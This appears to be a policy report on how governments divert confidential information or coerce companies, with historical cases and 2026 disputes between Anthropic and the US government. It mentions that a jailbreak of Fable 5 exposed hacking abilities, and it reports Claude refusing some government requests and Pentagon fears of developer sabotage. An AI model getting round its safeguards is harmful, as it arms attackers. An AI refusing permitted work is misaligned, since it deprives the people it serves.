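Americans have to tell the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) what they earn, owe and claim as expenses. Until 1976 the law did little to keep this information inside the agency. According to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *JCT Publishes Report on Federal Tax Return Disclosure* (2019), tax returns were officially public records, but the president decided through orders and regulations who could look at them. The head of any federal agency could request a return by writing to the Treasury to explain why he needed it. But officials frequently got the information without giving a reason, and by the early 1970s agencies were requesting millions of returns a year, according to *Access to Tax Returns* (1979), a law review article.

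Richard Nixon's White House wanted to use this system against its opponents. Tax Notes' *Nixon Aide Tried to Weaponize the IRS by Pressuring the Commissioner* (2023) describes a memo in which John Dean, the White House counsel, explained how to make the IRS "politically responsive". He complained that the White House had been unable to get information about its political enemies from the IRS, have the right people audited, or place Nixon supporters in the agency. He wanted the IRS commissioner to understand that "discreet political action and investigations" were part of the job.

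Dean and his colleagues sometimes succeeded by going around the commissioners. They often got tax information from an assistant commissioner, Vernon Acree, according to Time's *More Evidence*, which drew on evidence gathered for Nixon's impeachment. Acree also told one aide that an anonymous letter could start an audit. Someone in the White House leaked a tax report on the brother of George Wallace, the governor of Alabama, to a newspaper columnist. The report claimed that the brother might have hidden kickbacks, and the aim was apparently to spoil Wallace's re-election and keep him out of the 1972 presidential race. A leak like this requires only one damaging file, released at the right moment in a campaign.

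But Nixon's aides did not always get what they wanted from the IRS. Nixon forced out one commissioner, Randolph Thrower, for being too independent, but the replacement, Johnnie Walters, was no more helpful. In September 1972 Dean gave Walters a list of people whom the White House wanted the IRS to investigate. Walters went to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to ignore it, and the next year Walters gave the list to congressional investigators, according to Tax Notes. A congressional inquiry in 1973 found that the IRS had not harassed anyone on the longest of the "enemies lists", Edwards reports for History.com, although the White House had put pressure on the agency over Larry O'Brien, the chairman of the Democratic Party.

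The Nixon case is strong evidence that officials will try to divert confidential information, but weaker evidence that they will succeed. Walters could refuse partly because Congress had reorganised the IRS in 1952, leaving the commissioner as its only official the president appointed directly. The American AI testing centre has no similar protection, and its senior officials may end up reporting to the White House.

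Congress responded with the Tax Reform Act of 1976. It rewrote section 6103 of the tax code so that returns are confidential unless a specific exception applies, and it took away the president's power to decide who sees them. An official who wilfully discloses a return commits a felony and faces up to five years in prison, and the taxpayer can sue the government. The IRS must keep records of many of its disclosures and report on them every year. Since 1976, Congress has added more exceptions, and the Joint Committee on Taxation counts 13 categories of them. One category, for purposes other than tax administration, has 22 parts.

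### The dispute over taxpayers' addresses

In 2025 the IRS agreed to share information with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people who are in the country illegally. The agreement relies on an exception in section 6103 for non-tax criminal investigations. The requesting agency must make its request in writing and give the taxpayer's name and address. Only officials "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation may receive the information, and they may use it only for that investigation.

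The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that ICE then sent the IRS a computer file of about 1.28 million people and asked for their last known addresses, and that the IRS supplied 47,289. In 42,695 of these cases, the IRS matched the person by name and taxpayer number without checking the address ICE had given. ICE only had to put a five- or nine-digit number where the postal code should go. A judge remarked that an address such as "Don't Care 12345" would have worked, according to Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress Tell Court IRS Unlawfully Gave ICE Bulk Addresses*. ICE also listed the same contact person for all 1.28 million requests, as MundoNow's *Federal Appeals Court Blocks IRS Data Sharing With ICE* (2026) reports, so it is hard to see how that person could have been directly engaged in each investigation.

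In February 2026 the IRS admitted to the courts that some of the addresses from ICE were incomplete, with entries such as "Unknown Address". It estimated that this affected fewer than 5 per cent of its disclosures, or at most about 2,400 people. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, who had blocked the practice in November 2025, counted every case in which the IRS had skipped the check. She wrote that it had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times", according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*.

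On 24 February 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington found that the agreement itself was probably lawful, because section 6103 plainly lets the IRS give out an address when it receives a proper request. The attorney general, Pam Bondi, called the ruling a "crucial victory" and said that activist judges must not undermine laws set by Congress (Washington Examiner, 2026). But on 8 September the same court found that the procedure the agencies had actually followed was probably illegal, and it kept Kollar-Kotelly's order in place. Judge Cornelia Pillard called the government's complaint that the order would hamper law enforcement "a gripe with Congress, not the court" (The Straits Times, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*, 2026).

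By the time Kollar-Kotelly stopped the sharing, ICE already had the addresses, so Indira Talwani, a judge in Massachusetts, ordered ICE not to use them. Deportation is mostly a civil matter, so an address obtained for a criminal case is also useful for work that the exception does not cover. Talwani found that ICE was not "organizationally capable" of keeping its criminal and civil work apart, according to Thomson Reuters' *Gov Urges 1st Circuit to Lift Block on IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. The government appealed. At a hearing on 7 October, the appeal judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the exception could let it seek almost anyone's tax returns (Manganis 2026, *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*). No ruling had been reported by November.

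These rulings are preliminary, and a court could still side with the government. But the tax law has worked better than the census rules did in 1943. Outside groups learned of the sharing the year it happened, judges stopped it within months, and the appeals court warned officials of "steep civil and criminal consequences" if they wilfully break the law, as FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* reports. By the time judges stopped the sharing, the IRS had already given ICE 47,289 addresses.

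### The weapons inspectors in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction and set up the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that it complied. UNSCOM's inspectors visited military sites and put remote cameras in some of them. The commission depended on experts and equipment lent by governments, including the US government. Iraq had to admit these experts only so that they could look for forbidden weapons.

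US intelligence agencies had at least two ways of eavesdropping through the inspections. UNSCOM's leaders knew about an operation called Shake the Tree, which used commercial scanners to pick up the short-range radios that Iraqi units used when hiding things from inspectors. According to Time, Scott Ritter, an American inspector, persuaded Israeli intelligence to provide the scanners, and inspectors at first carried them in backpacks. This was arguably a fair way to look for hidden weapons. But *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999), published in the Boston Globe on 6 January 1999, reported that American agents had also listened to the units that guarded Saddam Hussein and had tracked his movements.

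In March 1999 Gellman, a reporter at the Washington Post, reported that American intelligence had also used UNSCOM's remote camera system for spying, apparently without the knowledge of UNSCOM's leaders. The US technicians who installed and ran the equipment had hidden antennas in it that intercepted microwave messages between Iraqi commanders. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* points out that the interception had nothing to do with finding forbidden weapons. If Gellman's report is right, this is the clearest misuse among the cases here, and it shows that a definition centred on information can be too narrow, because the technicians misused their access to collect something new.

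Officials disputed much of this. The US government confirmed Shake the Tree, but the White House and the State Department would not comment directly on the camera report. A White House spokesman told CBS News that no intelligence "gathered to support UNSCOM" had gone towards overthrowing the Iraqi government. This denial was narrow because the camera operation, as described, did not support UNSCOM. Richard Butler, who ran UNSCOM, denied that his inspectors were spies. William Arkin, a military analyst whom the UN secretary-general's office hired in 1998 to look into the allegations, disagreed. In a passage quoted on the blog Emptywheel, he wrote that UNSCOM had been used in support of Saddam's overthrow and that the intelligence was good enough for choosing bombing targets.

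The spying's effect on later cooperation is harder to judge. Iraq had already barred the inspectors in December 1998, after the United States and Britain bombed it, so the newspaper reports did not cause the break. The Arms Control Association thought the reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility, and, according to Solomon's *War and Forgetfulness*, the New York Times reported that they were making new inspections less likely. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, whose inspectors worked for the UN rather than their home governments. Its head, Hans Blix, insisted that governments could pass it intelligence but would get none back. Iraq still kept the inspectors out until November 2002.

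Iraq had other reasons for refusing inspectors, including the economic sanctions, and it had obstructed inspections for years before anyone wrote about the antennas. But the spying gave it a good excuse. Iraq had no inspectors for almost four years, and in 2003 the United States invaded, partly because of weapons that turned out not to exist. The governments that relied on inspections ended up knowing less, despite whatever the eavesdroppers learned in the 1990s.

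### How far the comparison with AI goes

In all three cases the information reached an agency with other work to do. The army used census figures to remove people, ICE can use a tax address for a deportation as well as a prosecution, and American intelligence had its own plans for Iraq. Most of these officials probably thought they were doing something important for the country. The same problem could easily arise at the National Security Agency, which helps test AI models and also spies abroad. Even if its staff mean to keep the two jobs separate, the agency may not be set up to do so, as Talwani concluded about ICE.

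An emergency helps officials get around a promise, but they don't always need one. Congress suspended census confidentiality because of the war, while Nixon's aides were mostly worried about winning an election. The 1943 list stayed secret for decades, but investigators had Dean's list within about a year, and lawsuits exposed the details of the ICE file in months. The later disclosures came quickly because a commissioner was willing to talk, or because someone could sue and demand documents. If a classified AI test is misused, there may be no official willing to talk and no way to get documents through a lawsuit.

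Most of the requests came from senior people acting through official channels. Morgenthau was a cabinet secretary with statutory authority and ICE had a signed agreement, so rules aimed at dishonest junior employees would not have stopped either.

AI developers are in a much stronger position than the people in these cases. The 76 people on the 1943 list had no idea that it existed, and few immigrants could afford to sue the IRS by themselves. A handful of AI companies with excellent lawyers are more likely to notice when an official misuses what they told the government, and to do something about it. They can also stop sharing the information they now give voluntarily, an option taxpayers don't have. But the Iraqi case suggests that doing so would also be harmful, because the government would lose its early warning about dangerous models.

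The Census Bureau can protect a person by publishing only totals, but with only five or six leading AI developers, a report that "one company's model failed" would not stay anonymous for long. Companies that volunteer information may also have weaker legal protection than taxpayers, since no statute like section 6103 specifically covers AI test results. China's rule that companies must report software flaws to the state is in some ways a closer parallel to AI testing than any of these cases.

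### Promises that governments kept

Three notorious cases don't show that diversion is normal, because officials' broken promises get reported and remembered while proper handling of information rarely makes the news. For 2017 alone, the Joint Committee on Taxation counted about 11 billion disclosures of tax information that the IRS had to account for, about 9.2 billion of them to the states. Most of these disclosures were probably routine, and 47,289 addresses is a tiny number by comparison.

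The known cases also understate how often information is diverted, because some diversions are never discovered. If Seltzer and Anderson had not looked in the chief clerk's files, historians might still believe that the Census Bureau never handed over names. Nobody has a good estimate of how many cases remain hidden. Even a low rate per record would not reassure an AI company much, because an official who wants to hurt a developer needs only one useful report. The leak about Wallace's brother, for example, involved one family's taxes.

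The best counterexample is the census after the war. Essex County, New Jersey, and the city of Denver thought the 1980 census had missed some of their residents, which could cost them federal money. They asked for the bureau's address lists to check. The bureau refused, and in *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982) the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the refusal. The Court held that Title 13 protects the raw answers, not only people's names, even from local governments with a legitimate reason for wanting them. In 2010 the Justice Department told members of Congress that the Patriot Act, the 2001 counter-terrorism law, did not override this protection.

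Two things probably helped Title 13's protections hold. The law has one purpose, statistics, while section 6103 has a long list of exceptions that agencies can try to stretch. The Census Bureau also had its own reason to defend the law, because people won't answer its questions honestly if they expect their answers to be shared with other agencies. The US AI testing centre has a similar interest in keeping its promises, as do aviation authorities that promise leniency to pilots who report their own mistakes.

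Still, Denver and Essex County were much weaker opponents than a president in wartime. The promise of census confidentiality was lifted in 1942 because the whole government wanted that, and the bureau itself asked Congress for the change. Title 13 has not yet been tested against a government united in that way.

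## Using information to pressure developers

An AI developer generally knows what it has told the government, so an official can use the information openly, by letting the company see what he might do with it and asking for something in return.

### How knowledge becomes leverage

Officials can use information to see where a company is vulnerable. A halt in sales hurts any developer, but much more in the month before a stock-market listing or when one product brings in most of the revenue. Officials can also use information to justify their actions. American agencies have to give reasons that a judge may later read, and a dated record of a failed test is a better reason than general unease. Finally, details make a threat believable. A company might ignore an official who hints at trouble over safety, but it will call its lawyers if he names the model, the safeguard that failed and the statute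 he would use.

Suppose a developer earns $20 million a day from its newest model, and an agency threatens to stop sales for 30 days. A full halt would cost the developer $600 million. Its lawyers think an order with little evidence behind it has a 10 per cent chance of surviving a court challenge, so the expected loss is $60 million, and it makes sense for the developer to concede anything worth less than that to end the threat. Then the agency obtains a confidential test report in which the model's safeguards fail badly. The lawyers now put the chance at 50 per cent, so it makes sense to concede up to $300 million, even though the agency has the same legal powers and is threatening the same halt.

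A developer deciding whether to give in to pressure makes the same calculation whether an honest regulator wants better safeguards or an official wants something unrelated, such as a discount on a government contract or silence about a bill in Congress.

The example optimistically assumes that a judge who is going to block the order does so before it costs the developer anything. If the ruling takes ten days, the developer loses $200 million however the judge rules and has another $400 million at risk. The threat is then worth $240 million without the test report and $400 million with it. The report adds $160 million instead of $240 million because the delay gives the agency considerable leverage even without it.

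The calculation also leaves out some reasons to refuse. A company may expect an official who gets one concession to ask for another, and its staff may leave if it gives in. The official may also not want to carry out the threat, especially if his own government uses the model.

### The order against Fable 5

The US government came close to this example in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models. This began in April with an earlier model, Mythos, which can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic thought it too dangerous to sell to the public and instead offered it to selected organisations to repair their own systems. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a reconstruction for Fortune, the first group had 12 members, and Anthropic added about 40 more US software companies in consultation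 with American security agencies.

Foreign companies and governments wanted access too. Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan take this account from the Washington Post, which also reported that one addition was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A person close to Anthropic said the government had asked it to cut off a global telecommunications company some weeks earlier and that it had quickly done so. Other news outlets suggested the company was SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. According to the Post, the growing list and the Korean company's inclusion damaged the security agencies' trust in Anthropic, and the NSA was already pushing for emergency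 export controls before the next model came out.

That model was Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on 9 June. It had the abilities of the Mythos class, with added safeguards against hacking, while Anthropic kept a version called Mythos 5 for approved users. A source close to the company told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*) that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and the government had not objected. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government helped test the safeguards, along with the British AI Security Institute and private testers, and that in thousands of hours of testing nobody found a universal method of getting around them.

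Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, ran its own tests after the release. Its researchers found a jailbreak and told Anthropic. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to raise it with Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and, according to people familiar with Amazon, also said that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. It doesn't name them, and a competitor would have had an obvious interest in making such a call.

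On Friday 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required government approval before Anthropic made either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, and warned of civil and criminal penalties.

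Under US export rules, giving a foreign national controlled technology counts as an export, known as a "deemed export," even if that person is in the United States. The rule makes some sense for a company that employs a few foreign engineers and knows who they are. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, according to The Hacker News's *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), and the order also covered its own foreign staff. It therefore shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, by about 10 p.m. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises other developers to consider whether they also need a way to establish their users' nationality.

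Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed the order on voluntary testing, which states that it cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing. The Commerce Department used export law to get much the same result as mandatory licensing. One person familiar with the matter called it a "de-facto licensing regime" and predicted that companies would no longer defy the White House. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government before release.

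### Two accounts of the same Friday

The administration says it acted reluctantly. David Sacks, an adviser to the White House on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, but he had refused. Sacks denied any link to the company's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that other officials said they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate. A source who knew the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the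 White House had never raised this suspicion with it.

Anthropic said the letter contained no specifics and the evidence was verbal. The company understood that the jailbreak had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It believed no developer could currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who agreed that the government's response was out of proportion. She thought the researchers had received the kind of help people need to defend their own systems.

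Officials and Anthropic may agree on more than they admit. Even if a jailbreak of Fable produced only what weaker models already offered, officials could worry that the same method would sometimes produce more, because Fable had greater abilities behind its safeguards. Anthropic replies that nobody has shown it such a result. It is a matter of judgement whether that was enough to leave the model on sale for another week, and an official could decide it wasn't without disliking Anthropic.

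Technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by the following Tuesday. On 18 June Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore access and write a joint framework for judging which future jailbreaks were dangerous. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) says the government gave partial permission for Mythos 5 a few days before the Commerce Department lifted the controls completely on 30 June. Users got Fable back the next day, after about two and a half weeks.

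The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, reports that Fable would now hand some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. If Anthropic accepted this change to settle with the government, the settlement also affected customers, who got a less capable product for ordinary work. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. That word could cover much more than safeguards, but the terms that became public all concern safeguards. If officials had been using Fable to win the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, one would have expected Anthropic to drop its lawsuits against the Pentagon,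 but it didn't.

### Was the Fable order a misuse of information?

Officials learned some of what they knew through oversight. Anthropic had told them about its partners and launch plans, and government testers had examined the safeguards. But the report that set off the order came from Amazon. If Amazon tested Fable on its own initiative, its call to Bessent was a tip from a private company, much like the campaign group's tip that started the New York insurance investigation in *Vullo*. If officials asked for the test, Amazon was in effect working as an outside evaluator for the government. Politico quoted an unnamed source as saying the government had asked Amazon for feedback. Nolan considers this unclear, and Amazon won't discuss it.

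The partner lists meet the first part of the three-question test for misuse, because Anthropic supplied them so that officials could vet who would use a dangerous model. The second part is whether officials used the lists for some other purpose, and on the administration's account they did not. An agency that finds a suspect company on a list of approved users has good reason to doubt the developer's judgement about access, and a jailbreak raises the same doubt. The third part is whether the order would have been harder to issue without the lists. It probably would have been a little harder, since the lists gave the NSA its argument for controls. But the government didn't act until Jassy called, and he could have called even if Anthropic had never shared a list.

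There is some evidence of a worse motive. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed its own action against Anthropic on 3 June, nine days before Lutnick's letter. Sacks had previously accused the company of scaremongering to win favourable regulation. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic in particular or extreme caution about national security. But the same administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, and it restored the models fairly quickly. Security seems more likely to be the main motive. A better test would be how officials treat competitors' models as they get stronger, starting with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which also had a limited release.

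Using information unlawfully is also misuse, whatever the motive. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", since Congress never designed these powers for models that people merely query over the internet. If he is right, officials misused what they knew even if they were only trying to prevent cyberattacks.

The ultimatum was coercive, whether or not it was legal. No published rule told Anthropic which jailbreaks were serious enough to require withdrawal, and the government threatened it with a severe restriction if it didn't comply within 90 minutes. Some coercion may be necessary when a dangerous product is already on sale. But Anthropic had volunteered its partner lists, which then counted against it, so the next company might send officials a shorter list. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, another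 think tank, warned that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, began earlier and involved much less inside knowledge. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in the 27 August *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

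American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for classified work, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The rules for military users were fairly loose and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contract terms, and Anthropic couldn't see what the military did with Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

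In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of them. Amodei defended those two by arguing that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans, and that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions on its own. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He was negotiating with Emil Michael, now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force.

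The Pentagon argued that the military answers to the law and to elected leaders, so a supplier shouldn't add its own limits. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. Michael also said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the military could call them for permission when it needed an exception. A commander in the middle of an operation would find that hard to accept, even if he agreed with the restrictions.

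Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon or anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on mobilising industry for national defence, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Anthropic as too dangerous to buy from and the second treated Claude as something the military needed.

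Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline expired, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On 3 March he issued formal designations under two statutes.

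The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began ending their use of Claude within days. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that a lasting ban would cost it at least half its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026 alone.

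Hegseth's written justification under the statute in Lin's case was based on a four-page memo that Michael had finished on 2 March, three days after the public announcements. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the company had become hostile in the press. But Anthropic can't access a model once it is running on Pentagon systems. The military and its cloud providers test each new version before they deploy it, and a deployed model doesn't change by itself. Lin concluded that the risk assessment was based on "a core misunderstanding" that Anthropic could have cleared up if anyone had asked. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

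### Two courts, two answers

Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by denying it notice and a hearing. She also found that Hegseth had misapplied the statute before her, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Government lawyers conceded that no law allowed him to forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. They defended the rest by arguing that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin didn't believe this, because the two restrictions had been in place for two years and no one had called them a security risk until the dispute became public.

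The judge cited *Vullo* against the argument that a contract dispute involves no speech, so the Supreme Court's ruling in the insurance case has already helped an AI developer. Her decision left the Pentagon free to buy from someone else. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal. The government had already appealed her March preliminary injunction, but both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until another court ruled.

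That court was the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Hegseth's other designation relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) explains that challenges under this law go straight to an appeals court. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for Hegseth's decision, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that they weighed the financial harm to "a single private company" against having judges manage the supply of military AI during a war.

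At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao focused on how unpredictable AI models are. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, sharply criticised Hegseth's decision.

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, and that the Act does not require bad intent, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after deployment. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic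 trained the model and could in theory supply updates, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. The judges also pointed to occasions when Claude had refused government requests, though Anthropic had since resolved those problems. They also rejected the free speech and due process claims.

Henderson dissented, disagreeing with the majority over the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk, according to the Clearinghouse's summary. She presumably thought Anthropic fell outside that definition, since she voted against the designation. Anthropic relied on her dissent when it asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes Anthropic's complaint that the majority had extended a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" to practically every government contractor.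 On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse, saying the case raised no question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending then.

The wording of the two statutes explains much of the difference. One refers to an "adversary", which is a stretch for an American supplier cleared for classified work, while the other refers to "any person", which certainly includes Anthropic. Lin also reviewed Trump's and Hegseth's public announcements, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the formal designation. But the two courts seem to disagree about whether the same events show that the government was retaliating for Anthropic's speech.

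For now the government has most of what it wanted, since contractors must keep Anthropic's products out of covered military work. Officials could also use the Act against other American suppliers whose restrictions get in the way, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*. Anthropic similarly warns in its petition that companies will risk punishment if they refuse the Pentagon (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

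### What information adds if a state can coerce anyway

The Pentagon used a little privileged information against Anthropic. Government filings mentioned that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Officials learned this because the government was a customer. But Hegseth could have made the same threat without it. He needed only the power to choose suppliers and the knowledge that Anthropic had said no. On Lin's view he abused his power, but the episode still fails the third question in the test for misuse of information.

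This is good evidence for the objection that what states know matters little because they can coerce developers anyway. Even in Anthropic's case, nobody needed a confidential briefing to see that a shutdown would hurt the company, because newspapers were reporting in June that investors valued it at $965 billion and that it was preparing to list its shares.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling also weakens the invented example, which assumed that an order with little evidence had a 10 per cent chance of surviving. Two judges upheld Hegseth's designation after the government had dropped its main factual claim. If judges defer that much whenever officials invoke national security, the chance might be 40 per cent without any inside knowledge. The threat would then be worth $240 million, and a damaging test report that raised the chance to 50 per cent would add only $60 million.

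The government lost its case in California because its justification was weak. Judge Lin stressed that nothing in the record gave officials a reason to expect sabotage. She would have found it much harder to dismiss a classified evaluation in which Claude had behaved suspiciously, even if the Pentagon had sought one because it was angry about Amodei's interviews.

Accurate information can also weaken a threat. The military's own testers knew how new versions of Claude reached its systems, and Michael could hardly have written the same memo if he had consulted them and taken their answer seriously. Officials who understand a model well may have fewer pretexts for threatening its developer, which is a modest argument for giving them more information.

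Information probably helps officials most by letting them apply pressure precisely and secretly. Lutnick's letter named two models, and Anthropic had withdrawn both by that evening. Hegseth tried to forbid every military contractor from dealing with Anthropic, a ban his own lawyers couldn't defend. With a confidential customer list, he could have telephoned the ten contractors that spent the most on Claude. Like the Rhode Island book wholesaler, they would have had little reason to sue, and Anthropic might never have learned why they left.

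Both of these disputes became public because Anthropic refused to do what officials wanted. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. They may have had none, or they may have thought it unwise to mention them. A developer that gave in to a private threat would have good reasons to keep quiet about it, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that they don't happen.

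## Taking ownership or control of AI companies

A government that pressures a developer wins one concession at a time, and the developer may withdraw it once the official who made the threat leaves. Ownership or control lasts longer and also covers decisions that no one has foreseen. No government has publicly taken over a frontier AI developer, so the American examples come mostly from steel, computer chips and minerals, where federal ownership has spread quickly since 2025.

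### Vetoes, shares and special shares

The weakest form of control is an approval right, which lets officials block a company's decisions without owning any of it. In the United States, many of these rights come from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American companies under section 721 of the Defense Production Act. According to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, the committee can attach conditions to a purchase, such as letting officials vet the company's directors, and the president can block the purchase if a security risk remains.

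The main limit on the committee's power to review investments is that a foreign investor has to be involved. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, took part in Anthropic's recent $65 billion funding round. The committee can review even a minority investment in a company like Anthropic if it gives the investor a board seat or access to sensitive technology.

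Equity stakes give the state a share of the profits and usually some votes. In August 2025 the US government bought 433 million Intel shares, or 9.9 per cent of the company, for $8.9 billion. Klaassen (2026) says in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* that much of the money was grants the government had already promised to Intel. Days earlier, Trump had called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China. According to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Trump said he then suggested the stake to Tan, who agreed.

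The legal basis was the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip factories in the United States. It lets the Commerce Department give companies financial assistance but does not mention taking shares in return. Lawfare calls the interpretation that it allows this expansive but not implausible. The department also paid Intel early and released it from most of its promises to build factories, which is harder to reconcile with the law's purpose.

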